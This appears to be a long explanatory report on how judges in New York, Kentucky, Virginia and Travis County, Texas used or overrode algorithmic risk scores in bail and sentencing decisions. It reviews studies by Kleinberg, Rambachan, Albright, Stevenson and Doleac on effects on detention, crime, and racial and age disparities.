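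The algorithm could reduce both missed court dates and racial disparities, but prediction alone did not reduce the disparities. When the algorithm followed only its ranking, Black defendants made up a slightly larger share of the people in jail than under the judges. Missed court dates still fell by about 23 percent when the researchers required equal release rates for each racial group. The smaller disparities came from this rule about how to use the scores, as in the simulation by Picard and colleagues, and would disappear if a court used the scores without it.

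The judges used as the comparison treated Black and white defendants unequally. Arnold and colleagues found that they released white defendants 5.3 percentage points more often than Black defendants with similar records. Differences in the risk of missing court or being arrested again explained less than a third of this gap. The other 3.6 points reflected different treatment of defendants who posed the same risk. The estimate covers unequal treatment from any source, including both prejudice and the use of race as a guide to risk.

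### What the model revealed about judges

Judges released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released missed court. If judges had good reasons, not recorded in the data, to expect these people to come back, few of them should have missed court. Among high-risk defendants, judges' decisions also hardly followed risk. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent about as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent.

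The additional defendants whom strict judges detained came from across the whole range of predicted risk, including many people who would probably have appeared in court. If strict judges differed from lenient ones only in how much risk they would tolerate, these additional detainees would have been the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges would release.

Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a second model to imitate the judges. It used the recorded facts to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, and so left out anything else that varied from one hearing to the next. Decisions based on these predictions had better results than the judges' own. In the notation of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, U, the useful information outside the record, improves judges' decisions, and ε, the noise, worsens them. In New York the noise seems to have harmed decisions more than the information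 helped, at least on average.

### Rambachan's reanalysis

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, pointed out that the comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues rests on three assumptions. Judges must all value release and detention in the same way, must not vary those values with the defendant's characteristics, and must all have equally good private information. A judge who is deliberately lenient towards teenagers would break the second assumption, and might look like a bad predictor even if their predictions were accurate.

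Rambachan therefore tested judges one at a time and let each have different values and private information. The logic starts from a simple decision rule. Let p be the chance that a defendant misses court, a the cost the judge attaches to a missed date, and b the cost of detaining someone who would have appeared. The judge should release the defendant if

p × a ≤ (1 − p) × b, that is, if p ≤ b / (a + b)

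Among defendants for whom the judge has the same a and b, everyone below the threshold should go free and everyone above it should stay in jail. Rambachan sorted these defendants into ten bands by predicted risk and checked that

highest rate of missed court among released defendants in any band ≤ smallest upper bound on the rate among detained defendants in any band

The left side comes directly from the data. The right side uses upper bounds on detainees' risk, which Rambachan calculated from the lenient judges' cases. If a judge fails the test, no values of a and b and no private information could justify that judge's decisions.

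The test has to limit which recorded facts a judge's values can depend on, because otherwise those values could justify any pattern of decisions. Rambachan tried several limits. One let a and b vary with the defendant's race and age, and another let them vary with race and whether the charge was a felony. Under these limits, prior missed court dates could matter only as evidence of risk. If judges also detained people to punish them for missing court in the past, the test would wrongly count that as a prediction mistake.

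The test covered the 25 judges with the most cases, who had heard 243,118 in total. After correcting for the number of tests, Rambachan found that at least 20 percent of them (five judges) made systematic prediction mistakes, or 32 percent (eight judges) in the version with felony charges. Both figures are minimums because the test can miss small mistakes. When the outcome included rearrest as well as missed court dates, at least 64 percent (16 judges) made such mistakes.

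The judges who failed treated the safest and the riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. All their largest errors involved defendants in the bottom two or top two risk bands, and most involved Black defendants. Rambachan detected no mistakes by any judge in the middle six bands.

Rambachan then simulated replacing the judges who made mistakes, and scored the results by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions. When an algorithm decided only the cases of the safest and riskiest defendants, the results were never worse than the judges' own, and were up to 20 percent better. When it decided every case, the results depended on the weights. Rambachan and Ludwig report that full replacement did better than the judges at most of the weights they tried. But when the weight on an unnecessary detention was between 0.3 and 0.8, it did no better than the judges, and sometimes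 worse. Rambachan found that the results were up to 25 percent worse at some weights.

Nobody knows exactly how the detainees would have behaved if released, so Rambachan calculated these percentages by comparing the lowest plausible scores for the algorithm and the judge. The data therefore can't rule out a 25 percent loss, but the algorithm might well have done better.

Kleinberg and colleagues held either detention or missed court dates constant, so they did not have to decide how much weight to give each. If one falls and the other stays the same, the city is better off whatever the weights. Rambachan's algorithm set its release rate according to the weights, so it could improve one outcome while worsening the other. The two results are compatible, and together they make a strong case for automating decisions about the safest and riskiest defendants and a weaker case for automating the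 rest. Both describe New York before 2019, when the state significantly changed the conditions under which judges could set bail.

### Deciding and advising

These simulations let the algorithm decide, but in the courts that adopted risk scores it only advises the judge. That includes the courts in Kentucky, where a law made judges consult the score. Rambachan and Ludwig write that judges will remain the final deciders, and that their comparison assumes a judge follows the tool "with 100% fidelity as a thought exercise".

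Let V stand for how good the results of a set of decisions are, on whatever scale a city prefers. Write D_H for the judges' decisions without the algorithm, D_M for the algorithm's own decisions and D_H+M for the decisions of judges who have seen its advice. Then

predicted gain = V(D_M) − V(D_H)

actual gain = V(D_H+M) − V(D_H)

The predicted gain exceeds the actual gain by V(D_M) − V(D_H+M), the value of the algorithm's decisions minus the value of the decisions judges make with its advice. Simulating the algorithm alone cannot estimate this difference, because D_H+M depends on how judges respond to the advice.

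Judges and the algorithm can agree on most defendants and still produce substantially different results. Suppose they would independently agree on 800 of 1,000 defendants. Any gain from using the algorithm must come from the other 200. If the judges override it in all 200 cases, the court can report that its judges follow the tool 80 percent of the time, although the tool has not changed any decisions.

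Judges advised by the algorithm could also do better than the algorithm alone. Rambachan's results suggest they could do so by following its advice for the safest and riskiest defendants and relying on their own judgement for the rest. Whether real overrides follow this pattern is a separate empirical question. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation attached to a score affected bail decisions separately from the score itself.

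The algorithms that courts adopted were also usually simpler. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for criminal risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. This probably matters less than whether the algorithm makes the decision or only advises the judge. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) tested a bail rule based only on age and previous failures to appear, and found that it performed about as well as much more complex models. A court might achieve much of the predicted gain by letting such a rule decide, and might achieve none if it gave judges a better model but let them ignore it.

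The 24.7 percent improvement is relative to New York judges who already received advice from the six-item checklist, a simple tool they were free to disregard. The simulation can't show how much of the shortfall came from the checklist's errors and how much from judges overriding it when it was right.

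## Kentucky: a law that made judges consult the score

Kentucky changed its bail rules statewide on a single day but left the final decision with judges. The state had used some kind of pretrial risk tool since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, but judges could set bail without hearing the result. Between 2000 and 2010, the number of people in Kentucky's jails and prisons grew by 45 percent, more than three times the national average (Albright 2019, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*). To cut the cost of incarceration, the legislature passed House Bill 463 in 2011, and Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in bail decisions (The Intercept 2020).

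The law took effect on 8 June 2011. It required judges to consider the score and made non-financial release the default for anyone rated low or moderate risk. It set no default for people rated high risk. Judges could still require cash bail from anyone, but they had to give a reason if this departed from the default. Albright reports in a later study of algorithmic recommendations that a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough of a reason.

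Judges made most of these decisions by phone. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviewed the defendant, looked up their criminal record and described the person and the alleged offence to a judge. The judge decided within a few minutes, and no prosecutor reviewed the charge first.

### The score and the default

The instrument was the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, which the state's pretrial agency built by fitting a regression to Kentucky court data. It combined missed court dates and rearrests in a single prediction, whereas the PSA predicts them separately. It also used facts from the interview, such as whether the officer could verify a local address. Albright lists the points it assigned.

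| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Another case already pending | 7 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address | 2 |
| Past failure to appear on a misdemeanor or felony | 2 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 2 |
| Drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Past failure to appear on a traffic charge | 1 |
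| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

Scores ranged from 0 to 24, with 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The hypothetical 21-year-old arrested for shoplifting has a pending charge, a misdemeanor conviction and a missed court date, so he would score 11 and count as moderate risk. The default would be release without cash bail. If the officer could verify neither his address nor his means of support, he would score 14 and count as high risk, and the default would no longer apply. In either case, the judge would hear only the risk level.

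The cut-off of 14 was a policy choice. Albright found that about 90 percent of cases fell below it, although judges had been granting non-financial release in only 32 percent of cases. A legislature that wanted to keep that rate unchanged would have applied the default only to scores below 4.

### Many changes in bail, few extra releases

Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using about one million Kentucky cases. At first, judges released more low-risk defendants without money bail, raising the share from 35 to 57 percent. But the share of all defendants who got out of jail within three days rose only from 63 to 67 percent, and missed court dates also rose. Judges then drifted back towards their old bail-setting habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that within a couple of years the release rate was lower than before the reform.

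A more lenient bail decision frees only people who would otherwise have stayed in jail. Albright estimated that the law raised non-financial release by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, which is 13 or 14 points across all defendants. In the other study, release within three days rose by 4 points. The studies use different samples, but a rough comparison suggests that most of the people who no longer had to pay would have paid within three days anyway, unless judges became harsher towards other defendants at the same time.

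This may also help explain the missed court dates. People who have deposited money can lose it if they don't turn up. If the law removed that incentive for people who would have been free either way, missed dates could rise by more than the few extra releases alone would cause.

Stevenson and Doleac also calculated that if judges had followed the default in every case, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, from 63 percent to 100. The actual rise was 4 points, to 67 percent, about a ninth of that. However, Stevenson and Doleac apply the 63 and 67 percent figures to low- and moderate-risk defendants alone, while Stevenson's own study gives them for all defendants. High-risk defendants probably had a lower release rate, so the possible rise for the other two groups was probably a little under 37 points.

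The 37 points measure how far judges departed from the default, but don't show that following it would have been wise. Releasing nine in ten defendants without a deposit would probably have led to more missed court dates. Unlike the New York simulation, this calculation doesn't account for them.

Judges also differed widely. Stevenson and Doleac found that some granted non-financial release to more than 70 percent of their low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others granted it to almost none. The median judge granted it to 37 percent, and so overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. One Kentucky judge quoted by Albright found it hard to defer to "this mathematical model that I don't really understand all that well".

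A defendant's chances therefore depended heavily on the county of arrest. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* examines county differences and reports that nearly 60 percent of Kentucky cases were subject to money bail.

### Why the racial gap grew

Before the law, white defendants got non-financial release about 2 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Afterwards the gap was about 10 points. The default was the same for everyone at a given risk level, so either the two groups differed in their risk levels or judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants.

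Albright's 2019 study examined 383,080 initial bail decisions about male defendants, made by 563 judges between July 2009 and June 2013. Black defendants had a different mix of risk levels, but this didn't account for the gap. Judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for others at the same risk level.

To find out why, Albright estimated the following equation separately for each risk level:

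b = α + φ₁L + φ₂B + φ₃(B × L) + ε

Here b is 1 if the judge granted non-financial release and 0 otherwise, L is 1 for decisions made after the law took effect, and B is 1 for Black defendants. The coefficient φ₂ is the racial gap before the law, and φ₃ is the change in that gap afterwards. If φ₃ is negative, Black defendants gained less than white defendants with the same risk level.

Albright then added controls in two steps to see whether φ₃ shrank. The first step added the facts available to the judge, including the charge and the defendant's criminal history. The second also compared defendants who came before the same judge in the same month.

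| What the comparison holds fixed | Low risk | Moderate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | Gap widened | Gap widened |
| Risk level, charge and defendant's record | Little difference to the result | Little difference to the result |
| All of these, plus judge and month | Mostly explained | Still widened |

For low-risk defendants, most of the change came from differences between judges. Judges in whiter counties responded more strongly to the default than judges in counties with larger Black populations. The statewide gap between low-risk Black and white defendants could therefore grow even if every judge treated the two groups alike. Albright suggests, but did not test, that judges in the larger counties, where more Black residents live, may be more experienced and so less inclined to follow a new policy, or may have seen more released defendants get into trouble.

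That explanation doesn't work for moderate-risk defendants. Even within the same month, the same judge overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar charges and records. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* (Molyneaux, 2024) reports, citing a later version of Albright's paper, that this disparity was visible only after the law. Albright calls the disparity "suggestive evidence" that judges make different predictions from the same score depending on the defendant's race.

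The breadth of the moderate category may have contributed. Albright's later study found that non-financial release became steadily less common as scores rose from 0 to 5, but hardly varied between 6 and 13. Judges could probably recognise someone with almost no record from the phone call, but could not easily tell a 6 from a 13. With only the label "moderate" to go on, they had to guess much of a defendant's risk, and some may have used race to do so. But the study can't rule out that judges also heard details of the offence that the court data did not record, and that these details differed by race.

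Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she accounted for different trends across regions. Her result and Albright's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. They agree about geography, since Albright also found that differences between judges explained most of the change for low-risk defendants. The remaining gap, among moderate-risk men, could be hard to see in an average over all defendants.

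The two studies also measure different outcomes. Albright looks at the type of bail a judge first set, while Stevenson's finding is about whether people stayed in jail. Since the law changed many bail decisions without changing who got out, the racial gap in bail could grow without a similar gap in detention. More Black defendants would still have to find money for their release.

Removing regional differences makes sense for a study of whether judges in the same place treated Black and white defendants differently. It is less suitable for measuring how the law affected Black defendants across Kentucky, since they gained less partly because of where they lived. No test of the score alone could have detected either part of the change, because the scoring rules were the same on 7 June 2011 and on 9 June.

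### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

House Bill 463 required judges to hear the risk level and gave them a recommendation on how to act on it. Albright's 2025 study, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates the effect of the recommendation alone. It covers about 131,000 initial bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring rules did not change. The law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for some offences. Albright excluded those offences so that the mix of defendants in the study would not change as well.

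The simplest comparison uses high-risk defendants as a control group, since they got no new recommendation. Bail decisions for this group barely changed, while the rate of non-financial release for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13.

This could overstate the effect of the recommendation, because some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law made it mandatory. Albright therefore focused on people just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. The court data recorded only the risk levels, so Albright reconstructed the total scores from the individual items.

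A person with 13 points and a person with 14 have almost the same predicted risk. After the law, though, the chance of non-financial release was 12.7 points higher just below the cut-off than just above it. There were three possible reasons for this difference. Let R be the effect of the recommendation, M the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and F the effect of prior felony convictions, which were more common just above the cut-off. Before the law there was already a difference of 6.5 points, which could not have come from a recommendation. If judges had always heard the risk level, then

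after the law: R + M + F = 12.7

before the law: M + F = 6.5

and so R = 6.2. Only 16 percent of people with a score of 14 got non-financial release, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 percent.

Suppose judges heard the level in only a share ω of cases before the law. The earlier difference becomes ωM + F, and subtracting it leaves R + (1 − ω)M. To estimate ω, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where people on both sides got the same recommendation. The difference there grew by 2.0 points, to 9.9 points, after the law. If that growth came from judges who had not previously heard the level, then 1 − ω is 2.0/9.9, or about 0.2, which means judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases.

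The effect of the recommendation is smallest if felony convictions made no difference at the upper cut-off. Then 0.8M = 6.5, so M is about 8.1 points, and the newly heard labels account for about 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves 4.6 points for the recommendation, nearly 30 percent of the base rate. Albright's range for these marginal cases is 30 to 40 percent. The data cover less than three months before the law, so the earlier differences are noisy and the range is less certain than it looks.

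Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had none of the instrument's risk factors. A judge would hardly need a score to know they were low risk. Non-financial release still rose by about 15 points for this group, which suggests the recommendation did more than supply information.

### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation can shield judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the decision looks like a mistake, but the selective labels problem hides unnecessary detentions. Stevenson and Doleac point out that Kentucky judges must win elections, and that voters may never notice when a judge jails someone who posed no threat.

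In Albright's model, a judge compares the expected cost of each choice. Let m be the chance that a person released without cash bail will miss court or be rearrested, and d the chance that cash bail will keep the person in jail. Let c_m be the blame for a release that goes wrong and c_d the cost to the judge of detaining someone. The judge grants non-financial release if

m × c_m ≤ d × c_d

Suppose m is 20 percent, d is 40 percent, and a bad release is three times as bad for the judge as a detention. The left side is then 0.6 and the right side 0.4, so the judge sets cash bail. If the judge can say that the law recommended release, the blame may fall by half. The left side then becomes 0.3, and the judge releases the defendant even though the predicted risk is still 20 percent.

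Albright found that the new default changed the decisions of judges who already knew the risk levels. This is evidence against the theory that recommendations affect judges only by informing their predictions.

The evidence that judges were avoiding blame in particular is weaker. Judges might have followed the default out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason. They might also have learned from it how much risk the state considered acceptable. Albright's data don't separate these explanations from protection against blame, and the model alone doesn't explain why the changes faded while the default remained in place.

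Some signs suggest that judges and prosecutors worry about blame. Albright cites a report that New York City judges "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. That case suggests that although a recommendation can protect judges from blame, a judge who releases someone against a recommendation for harsh bail may get more blame than one who had no recommendation.

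Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk assessment. New Jersey's governor appoints judges, and two successive governors promoted criminal justice reform. This fits the idea that incentives affect how judges use a score, but New Jersey also changed much else about its bail system at the time, so the comparison can't show how much the appointments mattered.

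### Releasing people without a judge

Kentucky also tried taking some decisions away from judges. Between 2013 and 2017 it phased in a programme called Administrative Release, which Albright (2025) evaluates in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*. People with low risk scores who faced certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanor charges, such as shoplifting or disorderly conduct, went free automatically. Judges still set bail for everyone else.

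Before the Administrative Release programme, judges had used two forms of non-financial release: release on recognizance, which involves no bail, and unsecured bail, which requires no money up front but which the person may have to pay if they miss court or are rearrested. The programme used only release on recognizance.

Albright compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same county before and after the programme began. The estimates are valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the programme.

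| Outcome for eligible defendants | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | Up 50 percentage points |
| Unsecured bail | Down 30 points |
| Cash bail | Down 20 points |
| Release within one day of arrest | Up 13.7 points, from 76% |
| Total hours in detention | Down 42% |
| Failure to appear | Up 3.3 points |
| Rearrest before trial | Up 0.7 points, not statistically significant |

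Detention fell by 223,000 hours a year, equivalent to 25.5 people spending the whole year in jail. For each additional missed court date, the eligible group as a whole spent 26 fewer days in detention. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a missed date burdens the court and how much a day in jail harms the person detained. Using earlier estimates of the fiscal costs, Albright concluded that the programme probably saved the pretrial system money.

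In minor cases, judges in some counties had mostly required cash bail, while those in others had mostly used unsecured bail. Albright used these differences to estimate what happened when automatic release replaced each type of bail.

Of the people who no longer had to pay cash bail, 47 percent got out within a day and would not have done so otherwise. Bail for this group was typically only hundreds of dollars, so about half of them apparently could not raise even that much right away. Kentucky has banned companies from posting bail for a fee since 1976, so defendants or people they knew had to find the full amount. The 47 percent estimate is in line with the figure Smith cites for $500 bail in Philadelphia.

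Cash bail brought some people back to court. Among those who would have appeared with cash bail, 12 percent missed a court date without it. Among those who would have avoided rearrest with cash bail, 4.6 percent were rearrested without it, although the statistical significance of this estimate depends on the method. Albright calculated that eliminating cash bail spared about ten people a longer stay in jail for every additional person rearrested.

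Replacing unsecured bail had almost no effect on missed court dates or rearrests. It did get people out of jail sooner, because previously even defendants who received a lenient decision had to wait for an officer to reach a judge.

Administrative Release reduced the use of cash bail far more than House Bill 463 had. Albright's estimates imply that the law's default cut its use by about a fifth among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 69 to 54 percent. Administrative Release cut it by 63 percent among those eligible. But the two groups differ. People eligible for automatic release had low scores and minor charges, and three-quarters were already getting out within a day. The results don't show what would happen if Kentucky automatically released everyone rated moderate risk.

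Automatic release also applies to every eligible defendant, so judges can't override it more often for Black defendants. Any racial differences in scores or charges would still affect who was eligible. Illinois went further in 2023, when it became the first state to end cash bail altogether. According to an account Albright quotes, the Illinois law uses "bright-line rules" to take options away from judges instead of trusting them to use those options sparingly.

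## Virginia and a Texas county: scores that changed decisions but not results

Virginia used its risk score at sentencing, not to decide who went free before trial. A sentencing judge may weigh how much punishment a person deserves as well as the risk of another crime, but a bail judge is not supposed to punish anyone, so the Virginia results apply only partly to pretrial courts. They are useful here because the state recorded both the recommendation and the sentence. This allowed Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, to study where judges departed from the recommendation and what happened as a result.

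Virginia adopted the score to save prison beds. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders, and to make room it set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. A new agency, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, built a score to identify the least risky quarter and tried it in six judicial circuits. The National Center for State Courts, in *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders*, judged the score effective at identifying good candidates for diversion and found that it had brought the state net benefits. Virginia launched a revised version statewide on 1 July 2002.

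### A tick-box on the sentencing form

The nonviolent risk assessment, as described in a 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac, predicts whether a person will have a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. It covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines already recommend jail or prison. The inputs include criminal record, gender, employment, marital status and age. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more previous terms of adult incarceration add nine.

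A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets. If the total falls below a cut-off, they tick a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just under the guideline sentence on the cover sheet. Diversion means probation or another sentence without incarceration. For someone facing prison, which in Virginia means more than 12 months, it can also mean a shorter jail term. The judge can find the score on the worksheets, but they don't give the probability of a new conviction.

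Ticking the box widened the range of sentences that counted as following the guidelines. Judges had to give written reasons only for going outside that range. A judge who ignored the box and imposed the ordinary guideline sentence apparently did not have to explain why, whereas Kentucky's law required a brief explanation.

Staff also completed the risk assessment in only about 70 percent of the cases that seemed eligible, and less often when the prosecutor had already agreed to a fixed sentence in a plea bargain. About 88 percent of felony convictions came from guilty pleas, so prosecutors sometimes made the decisions that look like judges overriding the tool.

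### Judges used the score, but totals did not move

People who scored just below the cut-off had a ticked box and people who scored just above it did not, but the two groups were otherwise much alike. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) puts the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, against an average of 10.7 months. Away from the cut-off, the relationship between predicted risk and sentence length also grew stronger by about a quarter after the tool was introduced.

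Judges nonetheless often overrode the recommendations in both directions. They diverted 44 percent of the people recommended for diversion and 16 percent of those who were not. Stevenson and Doleac found that the strictest judges diverted around 20 percent of the people with a recommendation and the most lenient almost 70 percent. Some of the strict judges may have had nowhere to send people, since judges divert more often in counties that offer an alternative such as mental health treatment.

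To estimate the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after its adoption, as Albright did for Administrative Release in Kentucky. The two groups' trends showed no sign of diverging before 2002. The estimates below use 64,675 sentences from the two years on either side of the change, except for new charges, where they use 59,208. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the appendix.

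| Outcome | Estimated effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | 0 to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |
| New felony charge within three years | +0.6 points | −1.0 to +2.2 |

The tool therefore did not detectably reduce incarceration or crime, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a large reduction. Recidivism measured by convictions within three years of release rose by 1.6 points, although new charges over the same period did not clearly rise.

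Judges had already been diverting about a third of eligible defendants before the tool existed. Afterwards they diverted more of those with low scores and fewer of the rest, so incarceration stayed level. The policy did not call for harsher treatment of anyone, but judges probably took an unticked box on the form as a warning.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders authorised longer sentences for people with high scores but never shorter ones for people with low scores. Yet the 2019 paper found that after the state adopted it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and their sentences became about 24 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges some cover for a lenient sentence, much as Albright argued about Kentucky's default, and several judges had told them so.

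### Why reshuffling sentences did not reduce crime

Moving jail time from safer people to riskier people ought to prevent some crime even if total jail time stays the same. It did not visibly do so, partly because the score was a weak predictor. Its AUC was 0.579, well below the range that Desmarais and colleagues found for pretrial instruments. The score's design was not at fault, since Stevenson and Doleac built a rival model with far more information, including race, and it reached only 0.591. Everyone eligible had committed a similar low-level offence, which made it hard to separate them by risk.

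A rough calculation shows that jailing riskier defendants in place of safer ones could have reduced reconvictions only slightly. Among people who served no time, the rate of new convictions was about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth than in the safest. Each time a court jails someone from the riskiest tenth instead of someone from the safest, it therefore reduces the number of people convicted again by at most 0.14 on average. With 1,000 eligible defendants, 100 in each tenth, a court would have to make 71 of the 100 possible swaps to lower the overall rate by one percentage point, or ten people. Judges changed sentences far less than that, lengthening those of the riskiest fifth by about 10 percent and shortening those of the safest fifth by about 7 percent.

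Stevenson and Doleac also found no sign that jail made people more likely to offend later, an effect that could have cancelled the benefit. People just above the cut-off, who served more time, were still less likely to face new felony charges seven years after sentencing.

### Youth as risk and as mitigation

The other reason is that judges often refused to count youth against defendants, though age was one of the score's most important inputs. Among defendants with the same guideline sentence, those aged 23 or over were 15 percentage points more likely to get a low-risk rating than younger ones. Yet with risk score, guideline sentence and judge held fixed, defendants under 23 got sentences about 23 percent shorter than older defendants. They were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison through diversion, whether or not they had a ticked box.

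If sentencing were only about preventing crime, this would be a serious mistake. But American courts have long treated young people as less to blame, because they are impulsive and easily led, and every state has a separate justice system for minors. A simple rule shows how that belief can produce the override. Suppose a judge incarcerates a defendant if

p × v + k > c

The judge incarcerates when pv + k is greater than c, where p is the chance of a new felony, v is the value of preventing it, k is the value the judge places on punishing this particular person, and c is the cost of incarceration. Suppose v is 10 and c is 3. A fully responsible 40-year-old has a p of 0.12 and a k of 2, so pv + k is 3.2 and the judge incarcerates. A 20-year-old has a p of 0.20 but a k of only 0.5, so pv + k is 2.5 and the judge diverts the riskier defendant, despite having estimated both risks perfectly. A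 researcher who left k out of the rule would conclude that the judge had mistaken the 20-year-old for the safer of the two.

The Virginia data can't prove that judges were lenient towards young defendants out of mercy, because judges who wrongly believed that young people seldom reoffend would produce the same pattern. The leniency hardly changed when Stevenson and Doleac added their own prediction of risk to the comparison, so judges were not responding to signs of low risk elsewhere in the record. That leaves mercy or a mistaken belief about age, and the long legal tradition makes mercy more likely.

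Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies, including the New York simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, may have counted such choices as prediction errors. The objection has some merit, because judges may dislike jailing teenagers at any stage, even though bail judges should not consider what a defendant deserves. But the objection does not refute the New York findings, because some judges failed Rambachan's test even when it allowed for leniency based on age.

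Judges may also have counted youth against a defendant without knowing it. Only 29 percent of Virginia judges in one survey were "very familiar" with the tool, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), which summarises an argument by Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin. A judge who doesn't know what goes into a risk score may take it as evidence of bad character when it mostly reflects the defendant's age. The problem goes beyond Virginia. San Quentin News' *Risk assessment tools designed against youth offenders* reports that the same two scholars estimate age accounts for roughly 60 percent of the COMPAS score for violent recidivism.

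Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by about 12 percent, both relative to older defendants. Judges' leniency reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

### Race and employment

White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence to get a low-risk rating. Race was not an input, and the gap came mainly from previous incarceration, employment, gender and marital status. Judges partly offset the effect of employment by giving unemployed people sentences about 7 percent shorter than those they gave employed people with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges feel some sympathy for a person who steals or sells drugs out of poverty.

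For race, judges' discretion had the opposite effect. Black defendants got sentences about 13 percent longer than other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Differences in recorded risk don't explain the gap, because the comparison also controlled for a prediction of reoffending that used race.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened the racial gap in sentences statewide, despite unequal scores and overrides, though the 2019 estimates could not exclude a relative increase of up to 12 percent in sentence length for Black defendants. Judges had sentenced Black defendants more harshly before the score existed, so it may have replaced one source of inequality with another. In the half of the courts where the tick-box seemed to matter most, Black defendants' sentences lengthened by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. This analysis was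 exploratory, and judges who use a score heavily may also differ from other judges in other ways.

Virginia later removed the socio-economic questions from the tool, as critics of such inputs recommend. Stevenson and Doleac found no resulting change in racial disparities, incarceration or recidivism.

### If judges had always followed the recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges strictly following the recommendations. They had to define strict adherence themselves, because the box recommends diversion without specifying a sentence, and its absence carries no particular recommendation. The appendix reports four versions of the simulation. In the table, "average sentence" means what judges typically gave people with the same score and guideline sentence, and the figures are percentage-point changes in the chance of incarceration.

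| People with a ticked box | Everyone else | All eligible | Under 23, relative to older | Black, relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incarceration | Actual sentence | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| 12 months' jail if facing prison, otherwise none | Actual sentence | −7 | +8 | 0 |
| 12 months' jail if facing prison, otherwise none | Average sentence | +5 | +11 | −2 |
| No incarceration | Average sentence | −7 | +16 | +1 |

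Younger defendants do worse than older ones in every version. The differences by race are small and mostly indistinguishable from zero, although in the first version Black defendants' sentences become about 18 percent longer relative to white defendants'.

The published article concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for youth. Whether young people would have been worse off in absolute terms depends on which overrides the state abolished. The effects by age can be roughly estimated from the share of eligible defendants who were under 23, about 27 percent. In the first version, which only forces judges to divert everyone with a ticked box, incarceration falls by about 23 percentage points for older defendants and 10 for the young, and no one gets a longer sentence. The last version also stops judges from making exceptions for people without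 a ticked box. Incarceration then falls by about 11 points for older defendants and rises by about 4 for the young.

A state could therefore have cut incarceration substantially by requiring diversion for people with low scores while leaving judges free to be lenient with everyone else. This might also have raised crime, an effect the simulation did not estimate.

### Travis County, Texas

A pretrial risk score had a clearer effect in Travis County, which includes Austin. On 14 January 2013 the county went from scoring almost no one to scoring more than three-quarters of the people it booked into jail. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that non-financial bonds rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted beyond two months.

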